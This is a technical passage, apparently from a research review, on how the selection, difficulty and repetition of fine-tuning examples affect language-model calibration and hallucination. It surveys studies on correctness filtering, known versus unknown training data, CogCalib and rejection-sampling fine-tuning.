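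Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, so the example above does not settle much. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, found that a weaker condition is enough for calibration. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for relabelling its confidences, such as changing every 70% to 60%, lowers its average loss on the whole population of cases. A predictor can satisfy this condition and still be poor. They suggest that large networks often come close to satisfying it because such a rule is simple enough for a few extra layers to carry out, so training should already have made any such change that lowers the loss.

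*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends this argument to language models. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. To do that, it needs an internal estimate, before it produces the first word, of how likely it is to give that answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

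Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss, but only on questions like those in the training data. It makes no such prediction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When they compared three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was badly calibrated, while the original model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. That comparison varied the training method, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty or the reliability of training examples affects calibration.

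Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reach a similar conclusion from a standard identity:

average cross-entropy = KL(data ‖ model) + constant

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero when they match. Minimising cross-entropy therefore moves the model's probabilities towards those frequencies. Xie and colleagues state that this depends on the training data being representative of the task.

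A model trained on representative data can still be miscalibrated if it is too inflexible to fit the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. In their example, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3, so the true probability is 50% throughout the overlap. The best S-shaped curve rises steadily there, so it is badly miscalibrated. Language models are far more flexible, and the more pressing problems for fine-tuning are the selection and repetition of training examples.

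### How selection and repetition break the guarantee

In the earlier group of questions, A is right 70% of the time, so a calibrated model has 70% confidence in A. A correctness filter removes every question where B is right. The average loss on the remaining questions is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in A, and it keeps falling until p reaches 1. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence in A, which is accurate on the filtered data but 30 points too high on new questions of the same kind. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states more generally that, after failed attempts are removed, supervised fine-tuning is a cross-entropy fit to the filtered distribution.

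The effect of selecting for difficulty alone depends on how difficulty is measured. If a researcher picks questions on which the model spreads its probability widely, and keeps the correct label whatever the model answered, the answer frequencies within that group remain unbiased. However, the model may become underconfident on easier questions if it doesn't distinguish them from the hard ones. If the researcher instead picks questions on which the correct answer had a low probability, the selection depends on the outcome. It favours questions the model got wrong, and so teaches too little confidence. Selecting for difficulty and selecting for reliability can therefore distort confidence in opposite directions, and the distortions won't necessarily cancel.

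Repeating examples can do harm in two ways. Copying some examples more than others changes their frequencies. If each A example appears twice and each B example once, A makes up 82% of the data instead of 70%. Repeating the whole set keeps the proportions the same, but on a second pass the model may recognise individual questions. It can then lower its training loss by moving the probability of each remembered answer towards 100%, without learning anything that helps on new questions. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Researchers trained those classifiers on small datasets until the models fitted every example, by which point training loss was a poor guide to loss on new images. Fine-tuning on a few thousand selected questions for several passes is more like that than like a language model's initial training.

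### The pull of one example

To see what a single example does, take a question with a fixed list of possible answers. The model turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the temperature-scaling formula at T = 1. If p is the probability of the correct answer c, the loss is

−ln p = −z_c + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The slope of this loss is p − 1 with respect to the correct answer's score, and with respect to any other answer's score it is that answer's probability. Training moves scores against the slope, so it raises the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability.

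If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, the pull on that answer's score is 0.05. If it gives the answer 30%, the pull is 0.7, or fourteen times as strong. The changes in probability differ even more, because a probability near 1 barely moves when the score changes. With two possible answers and a step size of 0.1, one update raises a probability of 30% to 33.0%, but raises 95% only to 95.05%.

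The same rule applies to each token in an answer of several tokens. Suppose nine tokens have a probability of 99% each and one has a probability of 30%. The uncertain token accounts for nearly 90% of the total pull, so a long answer can contain a single hard token even when the rest are easy.

The slope p − 1 is negative until p reaches 1. Training on an answer therefore never pushes that answer's own score down, however confident the model has become. In an unfiltered set, restraint comes from other examples. Where A is right 70% of the time, the average slope on A's score is

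0.7 · (p − 1) + 0.3 · p = p − 0.7

which is zero at 70%. The B examples supply the second term, and a correctness filter deletes it.

### Training on the model's own answers

Now suppose the training answers come from the model itself, with no filter. If the model gives A 30% and B 70%, then 30% of its samples push A up with a strength of 0.7, and 70% push it down with a strength of 0.3. Both products are 0.21, so they cancel. The general proof takes one line. For a model that gives answer y a probability π(y), the average update is

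Σ π(y) · ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to all the model's weights. The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested this empirically in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Their standard procedure differed from the proof in two ways: it trained on each answer twice, and it drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together held 95% of the probability. Under this procedure, the entropy of the model's answers fell by about 20% per round. It fell by 14% per round when they sampled from the full distribution instead, and by 6% when they trained on each answer only once. When they made both changes, entropy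 stayed flat, but they ran that version only once.

The standard recipe also made the model overconfident. The experiment started from a temperature at which the original model was roughly calibrated, but after training, average confidence on a separate multiple-choice test was 4.9 points above accuracy, while accuracy and AUROC hardly changed. The version with both changes kept entropy flat but ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the same test, so flat entropy did not guarantee calibration. Sumit and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their loop what a correctness filter would do.

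The mathematics can say what direction such a filter gives. Let q be the pass rate, which is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that training on correct samples alone follows the slope of the log pass rate:

∇ ln q = ∇q / q = average of ∇ ln π(y) over correct samples

The average update is no longer zero, because the incorrect samples that balanced it are missing. The update raises the pass rate on the training questions, and ideally training ends with a probability of 1 on correct answers and 0 on everything else. Strictly, this result requires fresh samples from the current model at every step. With a fixed dataset collected beforehand, the update has the same direction at first, and training then becomes an ordinary fit to the filtered answers. The endpoint still gives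 wrong answers zero probability.

This weakens the contrast Xie and colleagues draw between supervised fine-tuning, which they say promotes calibration by matching frequencies, and reinforcement learning, which they say causes overconfidence by concentrating probability on rewarded outputs. Davis and Recht show that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, also optimizes an increasing function of the pass rate (roughly the arcsine of its square root) and has the same ideal endpoint as training on correct samples. After a filter removes the wrong answers, the frequencies that supervised fine-tuning matches also reflect a reward for correctness. The two methods may still differ in how quickly they approach that endpoint and how close they get before training stops.

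### Which pass rates pull hardest

How strongly a question pulls depends on how many of its correct answers go into the training set. If every question contributes one correct answer, or the average of its correct answers, the pull is 1 − q. If each question contributes all the correct samples it produced, easier questions supply more of them, and the pull is q times as large:

q · (1 − q)

This is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5.

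| Pass rate q | Equal weight per question: 1 − q | Every correct sample kept: q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The choice matters most for very hard questions. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that a single success in eight attempts gets eight times as much weight under the log pass rate as under the plain pass rate. But a question with a 5% pass rate has about a one-in-three chance of producing any success in eight attempts, so even with equal weights its expected pull falls from 0.95 to about 0.32. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the second column's weighting for the usual form of fine-tuning on correct samples and describes it as a hidden bias towards easier questions. A researcher who intends to train on hard examples may therefore end up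 training mostly on moderate ones.

Reinforcement learning researchers use q(1 − q) to choose questions. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls this quantity learnability and points out that, in common methods, a question the model always or never solves contributes nothing to the update. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves that for a question with one right and one wrong response, the size of the update is proportional to q(1 − q). The size also depends on a second factor, which reflects how the model's weights affect the scores of the two responses and can vary between questions. A pass rate of 0.5 therefore may not give the largest update in a real model, and even a large update may not improve calibration.

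In the stricter sense of "hard but reliable", the model answers a question correctly in about three attempts out of four. The training signal from such a question is four or five times as strong as from one with a 95% pass rate, so these examples change the model more. It is unclear whether they change its accuracy or only its confidence.

### The case for the claim

If a model already gets an easy question right 95% of the time, training on it can raise the pass rate on that question by at most five percentage points, and any wider effect is likely to be a general increase in confidence. At a pass rate of 50%, the model has room to learn a fact or method that also helps with related questions. Accuracy could then rise along with confidence, so the gap between them would not necessarily widen.

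This argument is strongest for questions the model often gets wrong. When the model is unsure but its most likely answer is already right, greedy decoding returns that answer both before and after training, so training can raise only the model's confidence. For these questions, the claim depends on the model having been underconfident.

Some models are underconfident in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues asked models that had received no further training to reason step by step through grade-school math problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Training such a model on its correct answers should make those answers more common and bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. These results are the best illustration of the problem that training on hard but reliable examples might solve, though the team did not try such training.

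The self-training experiment offers a little support for the idea that difficulty matters. Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while shifting weight towards uncertain tokens makes it less confident. When they kept only the more confident half of the model's answers in each round, the model finished 4.6 points overconfident. Keeping a random half left it almost unchanged, at 0.3 points underconfident. Selecting answers the model found easy therefore seems to have hurt calibration, but this was a single run, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

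### The case against

Every answer in the filtered set is right, so a model that is 70% confident on those examples is underconfident under the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues explain good calibration by arguing that training should find any simple adjustment to confidence that lowers the loss. Here the same reasoning predicts worse calibration. If the model's top answer is right on every example, making its probabilities more extreme lowers the loss on all of them. This change is much simpler than learning new facts, and it also makes the model more confident on questions it gets wrong.

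The objection is weaker for examples found by sampling repeatedly until the model happened to answer correctly. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 70%, the training answer differs from the model's most likely answer. A temperature of 2 would make the probabilities less extreme, which would raise the right answer to 40% and lower the loss. Training on such examples therefore pushes the model to be less confident in its first choice, but a stricter reliability requirement leaves fewer of them.

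Whether calibration improves on new questions depends on the starting gap between confidence and accuracy and on how much each rises.

new signed gap = old signed gap + rise in confidence − rise in accuracy

The numbers below are invented. Both starting models get 60% of held-out questions right, but one has an average confidence of 65% and the other 50%.

| Training examples | Rise in accuracy | Rise in confidence | Gap if it started at +5 | Gap if it started at −10 |
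|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 7 | +11 | −4 |
| Hard, and the gain carries over to new questions | 11 | 9 | +3 | −12 |
| Hard, and the gain does not carry over | 1 | 9 | +13 | −2 |

Hard examples improve the overconfident model's calibration if the accuracy gain generalises, and worsen it more than easy examples do if the gain doesn't. The underconfident model's calibration improves most when it learns almost nothing, because the extra confidence closes a gap that higher accuracy would have widened. So if an experiment reports only a lower calibration error, the model may have learned a lot or merely become more confident.

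### Stated confidence and the missing failures

Fine-tuning on plain answers includes no example of what percentage to write. To teach one, a researcher has to supply a target or a score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question, check the answer, and then score the probabilities it gives to each percentage it might write:

loss = Σᵢ rᵢ · (y − i/100)², for i = 0 to 100

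Here rᵢ is the model's probability of writing i%, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in the ordinary Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its true chance of being right, so a model that succeeds two-thirds of the time should write 67%.

The proof averages over right and wrong answers. If a filter removes the wrong ones, y is always 1, and the model minimizes the loss by writing 100% every time, even for questions it usually gets wrong.

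A more careful researcher might use each question's pass rate as the target, so that the model learns to write 80% where it succeeds four times in five. Filtering still causes a bias. Suppose a set of questions all look alike to the model. Of these, 40% pass the filter and have a success rate of 0.8, while 60% fail it and have a success rate of 0.1. Training on the survivors teaches the model to write 80%. But when a new question of this kind arrives, the model cannot tell which group it belongs to, and its true chance of being right is

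0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

The model is still overconfident by 42 points, even though the targets were accurate for every question in the training set. Its expected Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.24 if it had learned to write 38%. If the model could recognise the questions that pass the filter, 80% would be the right confidence for them. But the filter uses an answer key that the model will not have later, so the model can learn to tell these questions apart only by differences that show in the questions themselves.

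Estimating pass rates from a few attempts adds a second bias. If a researcher tries questions with a true pass rate of 50% eight times each and keeps those with at least six successes, about 14% of the questions get through, and their average measured pass rate is 78%. The researcher can remove this inflation by basing the target on fresh attempts at the surviving questions. That doesn't fix the larger problem in the previous example, where the 80% was already accurate.

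Putting the failures back fixes this, at least in the part of the data that teaches confidence. Xie and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect attempts when they trained a model to judge its own free-form answers, and researchers who applied a correctness filter to stated confidence have seen the filter fail. A training set could still use only correct answers to teach the model how to answer, while using every question, passed or failed, to teach it how confident to be.

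## Experiments that vary how much of the training data the model already knows

A training set can also include questions the model fails, if an answer key supplies the right answers. To test how such questions affect calibration, Wang and colleagues sorted questions with SliCK and fine-tuned models on different mixtures of HighlyKnown and Unknown questions. The more Unknown questions a model trained on, the better its calibration.

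This is probably the most direct evidence that the difficulty of training examples affects calibration, but it addresses only the difficulty part of the claim. The experiment left out MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions, which include most of the examples that might count as hard but reliable.

### Replacing known data with unknown data

The main experiment used Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each. Wang and colleagues built six training sets of equal size from known and unknown data, raising the share of known data from 0% in the first set to 100% in the sixth in steps of 20 percentage points. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set using LoRA and tested it on new OpenBookQA questions, ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions) and MathQA (mathematics word problems). They measured the model's confidence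 as the highest probability it gave to any candidate for the first token of its answer.

On all three tests, ECE rose as the share of known data grew. Calibration was worse even with one-fifth known data than with none. Accuracy showed no regular trend, so differences in accuracy alone do not explain the change in ECE. The paper presents these results in graphs and does not give exact values for each ratio.

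The result went in the same direction for Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, when the training questions came from MathQA, and when the researchers turned a medical multiple-choice set, MedMCQA, into open-ended questions. It also did when they updated all of Llama3-8B's weights instead of using LoRA. However, these comparisons are between fine-tuned models. They show that training on unknown data left a model better calibrated than training on known data did, but not that it improved the model's calibration from before fine-tuning.

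Wang and colleagues also tracked accuracy and confidence during training. With known data, accuracy on the OpenBookQA test levelled off after about 200 steps, or roughly 400 examples at the paper's batch size of two. Confidence kept rising, as we would expect from the training loss, and the gap between the two widened. With unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together.

After training on unknown data, the model's confidence also discriminated better between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 at step 600, compared with 0.77 for known data. The model trained on known data had an average confidence above 85% on both its right answers and its wrong ones. Temperature scaling mostly preserves the ranking of answers, so it would probably not have removed this difference. If the result is sound, the choice of training examples affected how answers ranked by confidence as well as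 the general level of confidence.

The size of the AUROC difference is uncertain. The OpenBookQA test has 500 questions, and if each model got about 80 wrong, the standard error of each AUROC would be between 0.02 and 0.03. A difference of 0.08 is then unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true difference could easily be half that. Three repeated runs gave similar average confidences by step 600, with standard deviations below two points. Earlier in training, the runs on unknown data varied by as much as 6.7 points.

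### What "unknown" means on a multiple-choice test

A question counts as Unknown only if all 170 of the model's answers are wrong. On a four-option question, this doesn't mean that the model has no idea of the answer, because a model with no idea would pick the right option about 40 times in 160 samples.

Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 10% and one wrong option 90%. The sampling temperature of 0.5 changes odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 81, so the right option appears in about 1.2% of samples. Over 160 samples, it would appear at least once about 86% of the time, in which case the question would not count as Unknown. So on most Unknown questions, the model must give the right option a probability far below 10%, often because it is confident in a wrong one.

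This offers a simpler explanation for the improvement in calibration. Training on questions chosen because the model gets them wrong lowers its confidence, which improves calibration in an overconfident model whether or not it learns any science. Choosing questions by how widely the model spreads its probability across possible answers would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of repeated failure. Nobody seems to have done this and measured calibration.

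Some of these questions may also have faulty answer keys, since a capable model that rejects the official answer 170 times out of 170 is sometimes right. Training on data that strongly conflicts with what a model knows can also harm its performance. *KaFT* (2025), which studies fine-tuning for specialised subjects, reports catastrophic drops in performance after such training, and reports that giving the conflicting data an appropriate weight worked better than removing it.

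### Deleting known data

If known data makes a model overconfident, removing some of it might improve calibration. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing different shares of the known examples from the ordinary training sets. Removing 25% improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, the dataset used for the main ratio experiment. Accuracy improved consistently as they removed known data. If the OpenBookQA model was overconfident, as the plain fine-tuned version was, its confidence must have risen more than its accuracy.

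Wang and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagreed because each dataset has its own best proportion of known data. Another possible reason is that the ratio experiment replaced every known example it removed with an unknown one, while deletion only made the dataset smaller. Deletion may also barely change the mixture. If a set has 3,600 known examples and 400 unknown ones, deleting a quarter of the known examples lowers their share from 90% to 87%.

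The deletion test is a better guide to practice than the ratio experiment, because a developer usually has one pool of questions, must decide which to drop, and cannot count on having enough hard questions to replace them. In that test, dropping easy questions did not consistently improve calibration. The same could be true of keeping only hard but reliable examples.

### CogCalib

Wang and colleagues' own remedy keeps all the data but discourages high confidence on the known part. They call it CogCalib, for cognition-aware calibration. For each training example, the loss is

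loss = cross-entropy + I · α · penalty

where α sets the strength of the penalty. I is 1 if the model already has a low loss on the right answer, which marks the example as known, and 0 otherwise. Unknown examples therefore get ordinary fine-tuning.

The loss threshold that separates known from unknown examples has to change during training, because the model keeps learning. At regular intervals, such as after each pass through the data, the program runs the model on a separate set of questions, records which answers are right, and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong. A short period of ordinary training comes first, so that an unfamiliar answer format does not by itself cause a high loss. The threshold separated known from unknown examples with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice data and about 84% on the two open-ended datasets.

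The team tried three penalties. The first, label smoothing, lowers the target probability for the right answer from 100% to about 90% and shares the rest among the alternatives. The second penalises gaps between raw scores only when the gaps exceed a set margin, and the third rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B with label smoothing.

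| Dataset | Accuracy, plain SFT | ECE, plain SFT | ECE, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 85.6% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 81.6% | 4.8% |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 20.5% | 15.4% | 80.1% | 8.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 84.5% | 4.1% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 90.2% | 2.0% |

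Averaged over the three penalties, ECE on these datasets was 65% lower than with plain SFT and 56% lower than with temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. CogCalib also lowered ECE in the other three models. For example, Mistral-7B's ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 25.9% to 9.6%.

These are large improvements, but much of the gain looks like a general reduction in confidence. If nearly all of a model's calibration error is overconfidence, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average confidence. For plain SFT, the sums range from 96% to 99.6%, so the model was almost certain of its answers on every dataset. With CogCalib they range from 86% to 92%, close to the 90% target that label smoothing sets. Accuracy was between 78% and 91% on all five datasets, so a confidence of about 90% is fairly close to the accuracy on each.

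The results on harder questions support this reading. Wang and colleagues trained Llama2-13B on OpenBookQA with the label-smoothing version of CogCalib and tested it on other subjects. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 76% and its ECE 7.6%, which implies an average confidence of about 84%. On psychology questions, its accuracy fell to 64% and its ECE rose to 20.8%, which implies an average confidence of about 85%. The model seems to have been no less confident on a subject it knew much less well. With plain SFT, average confidence was about 94% in both cases. The paper does not report AUROC for CogCalib, so it does not show whether the method made confidence more useful for finding errors within a test.

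If the gain is mostly a general reduction in confidence, temperature scaling should have achieved much of it, since a high enough temperature can bring average confidence down from 96% to 85%. Yet on OpenBookQA, scaling lowered ECE only from 11.2% to 9.9%, which suggests that the fitted temperature was too low. Wang and colleagues say they chose the temperature by minimising ECE directly, whereas the usual method minimises log loss. A better-fitted temperature might have brought ECE much closer to CogCalib's, at least on questions like those in the training data.

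There is better evidence that the choice of which examples to penalise matters. The team compared CogCalib, which penalises confidence only on known examples, with penalising it on every example and on a random set of the same size as the known set. CogCalib had better accuracy and calibration than both alternatives in the tasks they compared. In a separate test with 1,000 medical questions, penalising confidence on unknown examples consistently lowered accuracy on other subjects, while penalising it on known examples made little difference. Apparently, a model needs the full training signal while it is still learning an answer.

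The results were less robust to the choice of penalty. The paper reports ARC-Challenge results for the version that rewards spreading out probability at four strengths. One gave an ECE of 7.2%, and the other three gave between 15.4% and 15.9%, worse than the 12.3% from temperature scaling.

CogCalib would treat many hard but reliable examples as known. If a model's most probable answer is right but has a probability of only 40%, the threshold procedure still counts it as right. If the answer's loss is below the threshold, the penalty limits how far training can raise the model's confidence in it. That is useful if the model is overconfident overall, as these fine-tuned models were. But the case for training on hard but reliable examples assumes that the model is underconfident about them, and CogCalib would make that underconfidence harder to correct.

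### The cost of learning unknown facts

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate about facts it knew before. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown questions in training sets of fixed size. They then tested the model on facts that did not appear in the training set, so it had to rely on what it already knew. They used the results to study hallucination, where a model gives a plausible but false answer.

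The harm depended on the length of training. PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples then made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set, and accuracy was lower whenever that set included unknown examples.

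A simple equation fitted this relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 41% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and about 36% when it has learned both halves. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for types of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

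Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated known from unknown facts more clearly by inventing the facts. They created 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They then further pretrained a small Qwen model on the facts for 2,000 of them. Half of these people supplied known examples for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test. The remaining 1,000 people supplied unknown examples.

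When the model already knew all the fine-tuning data, it gave the right birth year for 55% of the test people. When the researchers replaced only the birth-year examples with unknown ones, this fell to 25%, even though the model had already learned the test people's birth years. In the matching experiment on universities, accuracy fell from 44% to 18%. Accuracy on other kinds of question fell much less. Results were similar for real facts, where accuracy fell by an average of 37% on the kind of question whose examples were now unknown and by 3% on the other kinds in the training set.

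The mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of question mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. A small number of unknown birth years did much more harm when the training set contained no known birth years. Dang and colleagues also found that, as the model learned unknown facts, its attention to the person's name in the question decreased. Limiting changes in the model's attention layers during training reduced the loss of accuracy, which suggests the shift in attention was part of the cause.

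They then trained on unknown examples first and known examples last. Even when known examples made up only 5% of the total, this order gave much higher accuracy than shuffling the same examples together. At 20%, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known data. None of these experiments measured confidence, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that ending on known data would raise it.

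### Better calibration with more false answers

These findings do not rule out that fine-tuning on unknown facts improves calibration. It could, for example, turn a model that is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 95% into one that is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 62%. The gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 15 points to two, but the model would give twice as many wrong answers.

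The evidence does not establish that fine-tuning on unknown data usually lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw no steady fall in accuracy as the share of unknown data grew, and accuracy even rose when they deleted known data. Their questions mostly had four options, while Gekhman and colleagues used open-ended questions and saw accuracy fall mainly after long training. Measuring the trade-off would require tracking both calibration and accuracy on previously known facts in the same models as training continued. For now, a developer who adds unknown data to improve calibration should at least check accuracy on previously known facts and stop training before the model has memorised all the examples.

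A different set of experiments suggests how both effects could come from the same training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model struggles to learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. They argue that it later responds to unfamiliar questions with a blind guess based on those common answers.

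To test the idea, researchers made two versions of a multiple-choice training set that differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions. In one, the right answers to these questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in the other, half were B and half were C. Llama2 7B fine-tuned on either version favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards 50% B and 50% C.

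A model that is guessing is well calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly across the options. If it gives each of four options 25%, it will be right about a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence, and its average log loss will be 1.39. If it instead put 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy would be the same, but its average loss would be about 3.5. Unfamiliar training examples therefore strongly push the model to lower its confidence when it does not know the answer, while training on known data alone does not. This could explain why Wang and colleagues' models separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on unknown data, although Kang and colleagues did not measure ECE or AUROC.

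When a model guesses blindly on an open-ended question, it makes up an answer. For example, a model asked about an obscure person's occupation may have learned to name a common one. Its token probabilities could correctly indicate that the answer is unlikely to be right, but a user who sees only the text would read an unhedged false statement. The model can therefore hallucinate even when its token-probability confidence is well calibrated.

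Changing the training answers can make a model admit ignorance instead of guessing blindly. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the phrase had to be paired with questions the model could not answer.

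Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43% to 62%, and it answered 59% of them. That is about 36 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 before, so the model also withheld some answers it would have got right. The benefit lasted through long training, while accuracy without the replacement fell to 39%.

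This mechanism is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning on hard but reliable examples improves calibration. A reliability filter removes the questions the model cannot answer, so it also removes the examples that could train the model to respond well to such questions.

### Training on partly known facts

The MaybeKnown category comes closest to hard but reliable examples. To test each SliCK category separately, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized training sets that each contained only one category, and compared these with a set containing the natural mixture.

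| Training set | Accuracy on all test questions, early stopping | Accuracy on all test questions, 50 passes | Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

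Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy, which barely fell with long training. Compared with training on HighlyKnown examples, it raised accuracy on new MaybeKnown questions by nearly ten points and only slightly lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. So moderately hard examples can teach a model something that carries over to new questions, which is one of the conditions under which they should help an overconfident model. The natural mixture did equally well with early stopping, though, so a developer may only need to include MaybeKnown examples, not discard the rest.

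WeaklyKnown examples behaved more like Unknown ones. Long training on them lowered overall accuracy by nearly four points. Much of the training data would be WeaklyKnown under the looser reading of the claim, in which someone samples until a correct answer turns up.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on only the MaybeKnown examples from a pool of factual questions, then sorted the whole pool again. Of the MaybeKnown questions, 52% had become HighlyKnown, 27% had stayed MaybeKnown, and 22% had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, even though the model had just trained on their answers. For LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 46%, 47% and 7%.

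Fine-tuning also affected questions outside the training set. About 31% of Qwen2-7B's WeaklyKnown questions moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, while 21% of its HighlyKnown questions moved down. Some of this movement is noise, because a question near a boundary can change category when the same model is tested twice. Li and colleagues retested the models without fine-tuning and concluded that training accounted for a significant part of the movement.

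When a question moves from MaybeKnown to HighlyKnown, the model is giving the right answer more consistently, so its confidence in right answers probably rose on many questions. But these categories depend only on how often the model answers correctly, and neither study of MaybeKnown training measured confidence in wrong answers. If the model also became more consistent in its wrong answers, its calibration could have worsened while its accuracy improved.

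## Experiments that train on the model's own correct answers

In the experiments on known and unknown data, the training answers came from an answer key. Other experiments train the model on its own answers, keeping only the correct ones. Because every example has been checked for correctness, these experiments are relevant to whether reliable examples improve calibration, but few of them choose questions by difficulty. None appears to report how calibration changed for questions with different pass rates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* comes closest because it sorts questions by how many of ten attempts succeed, but it trains the model to state its confidence as well as to answer.

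### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model samples several answers to each question, a program compares them with the answer key and discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. *HS-STaR* (2025) describes this last step as using the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the model's own text, including any reasoning it wrote before the answer.

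Keeping every right answer favours easy questions. With ten attempts per question, 100 questions with a 90% pass rate supply about 900 right answers, while 100 with a 20% pass rate supply about 200. Keeping at most one right answer per question gives about 100 easy examples and 89 hard ones.

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats the cycle over several rounds. In the original version, as *V-STaR* (2024) describes it, the model makes one attempt at each question with greedy decoding. If the attempt fails, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. It then trains on both its successful attempts and its hinted solutions. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that some later versions retrain the original model in every round, while others continue from the latest model. Continuing from the latest model would let any rise in confidence build up.

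A hinted solution ends in the right answer, but the model needed help to produce it, so it is not a hard but reliable example. STaR also works poorly where guessing is easy. On yes-or-no questions, many right answers come with bad reasoning, and the paper leaves open how to filter them out.

*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline and reports that STaR often damages calibration. This is evidence against the claim that training on reliable examples improves calibration, although some of the damage may come from STaR's repeated training rounds or its hinted solutions.

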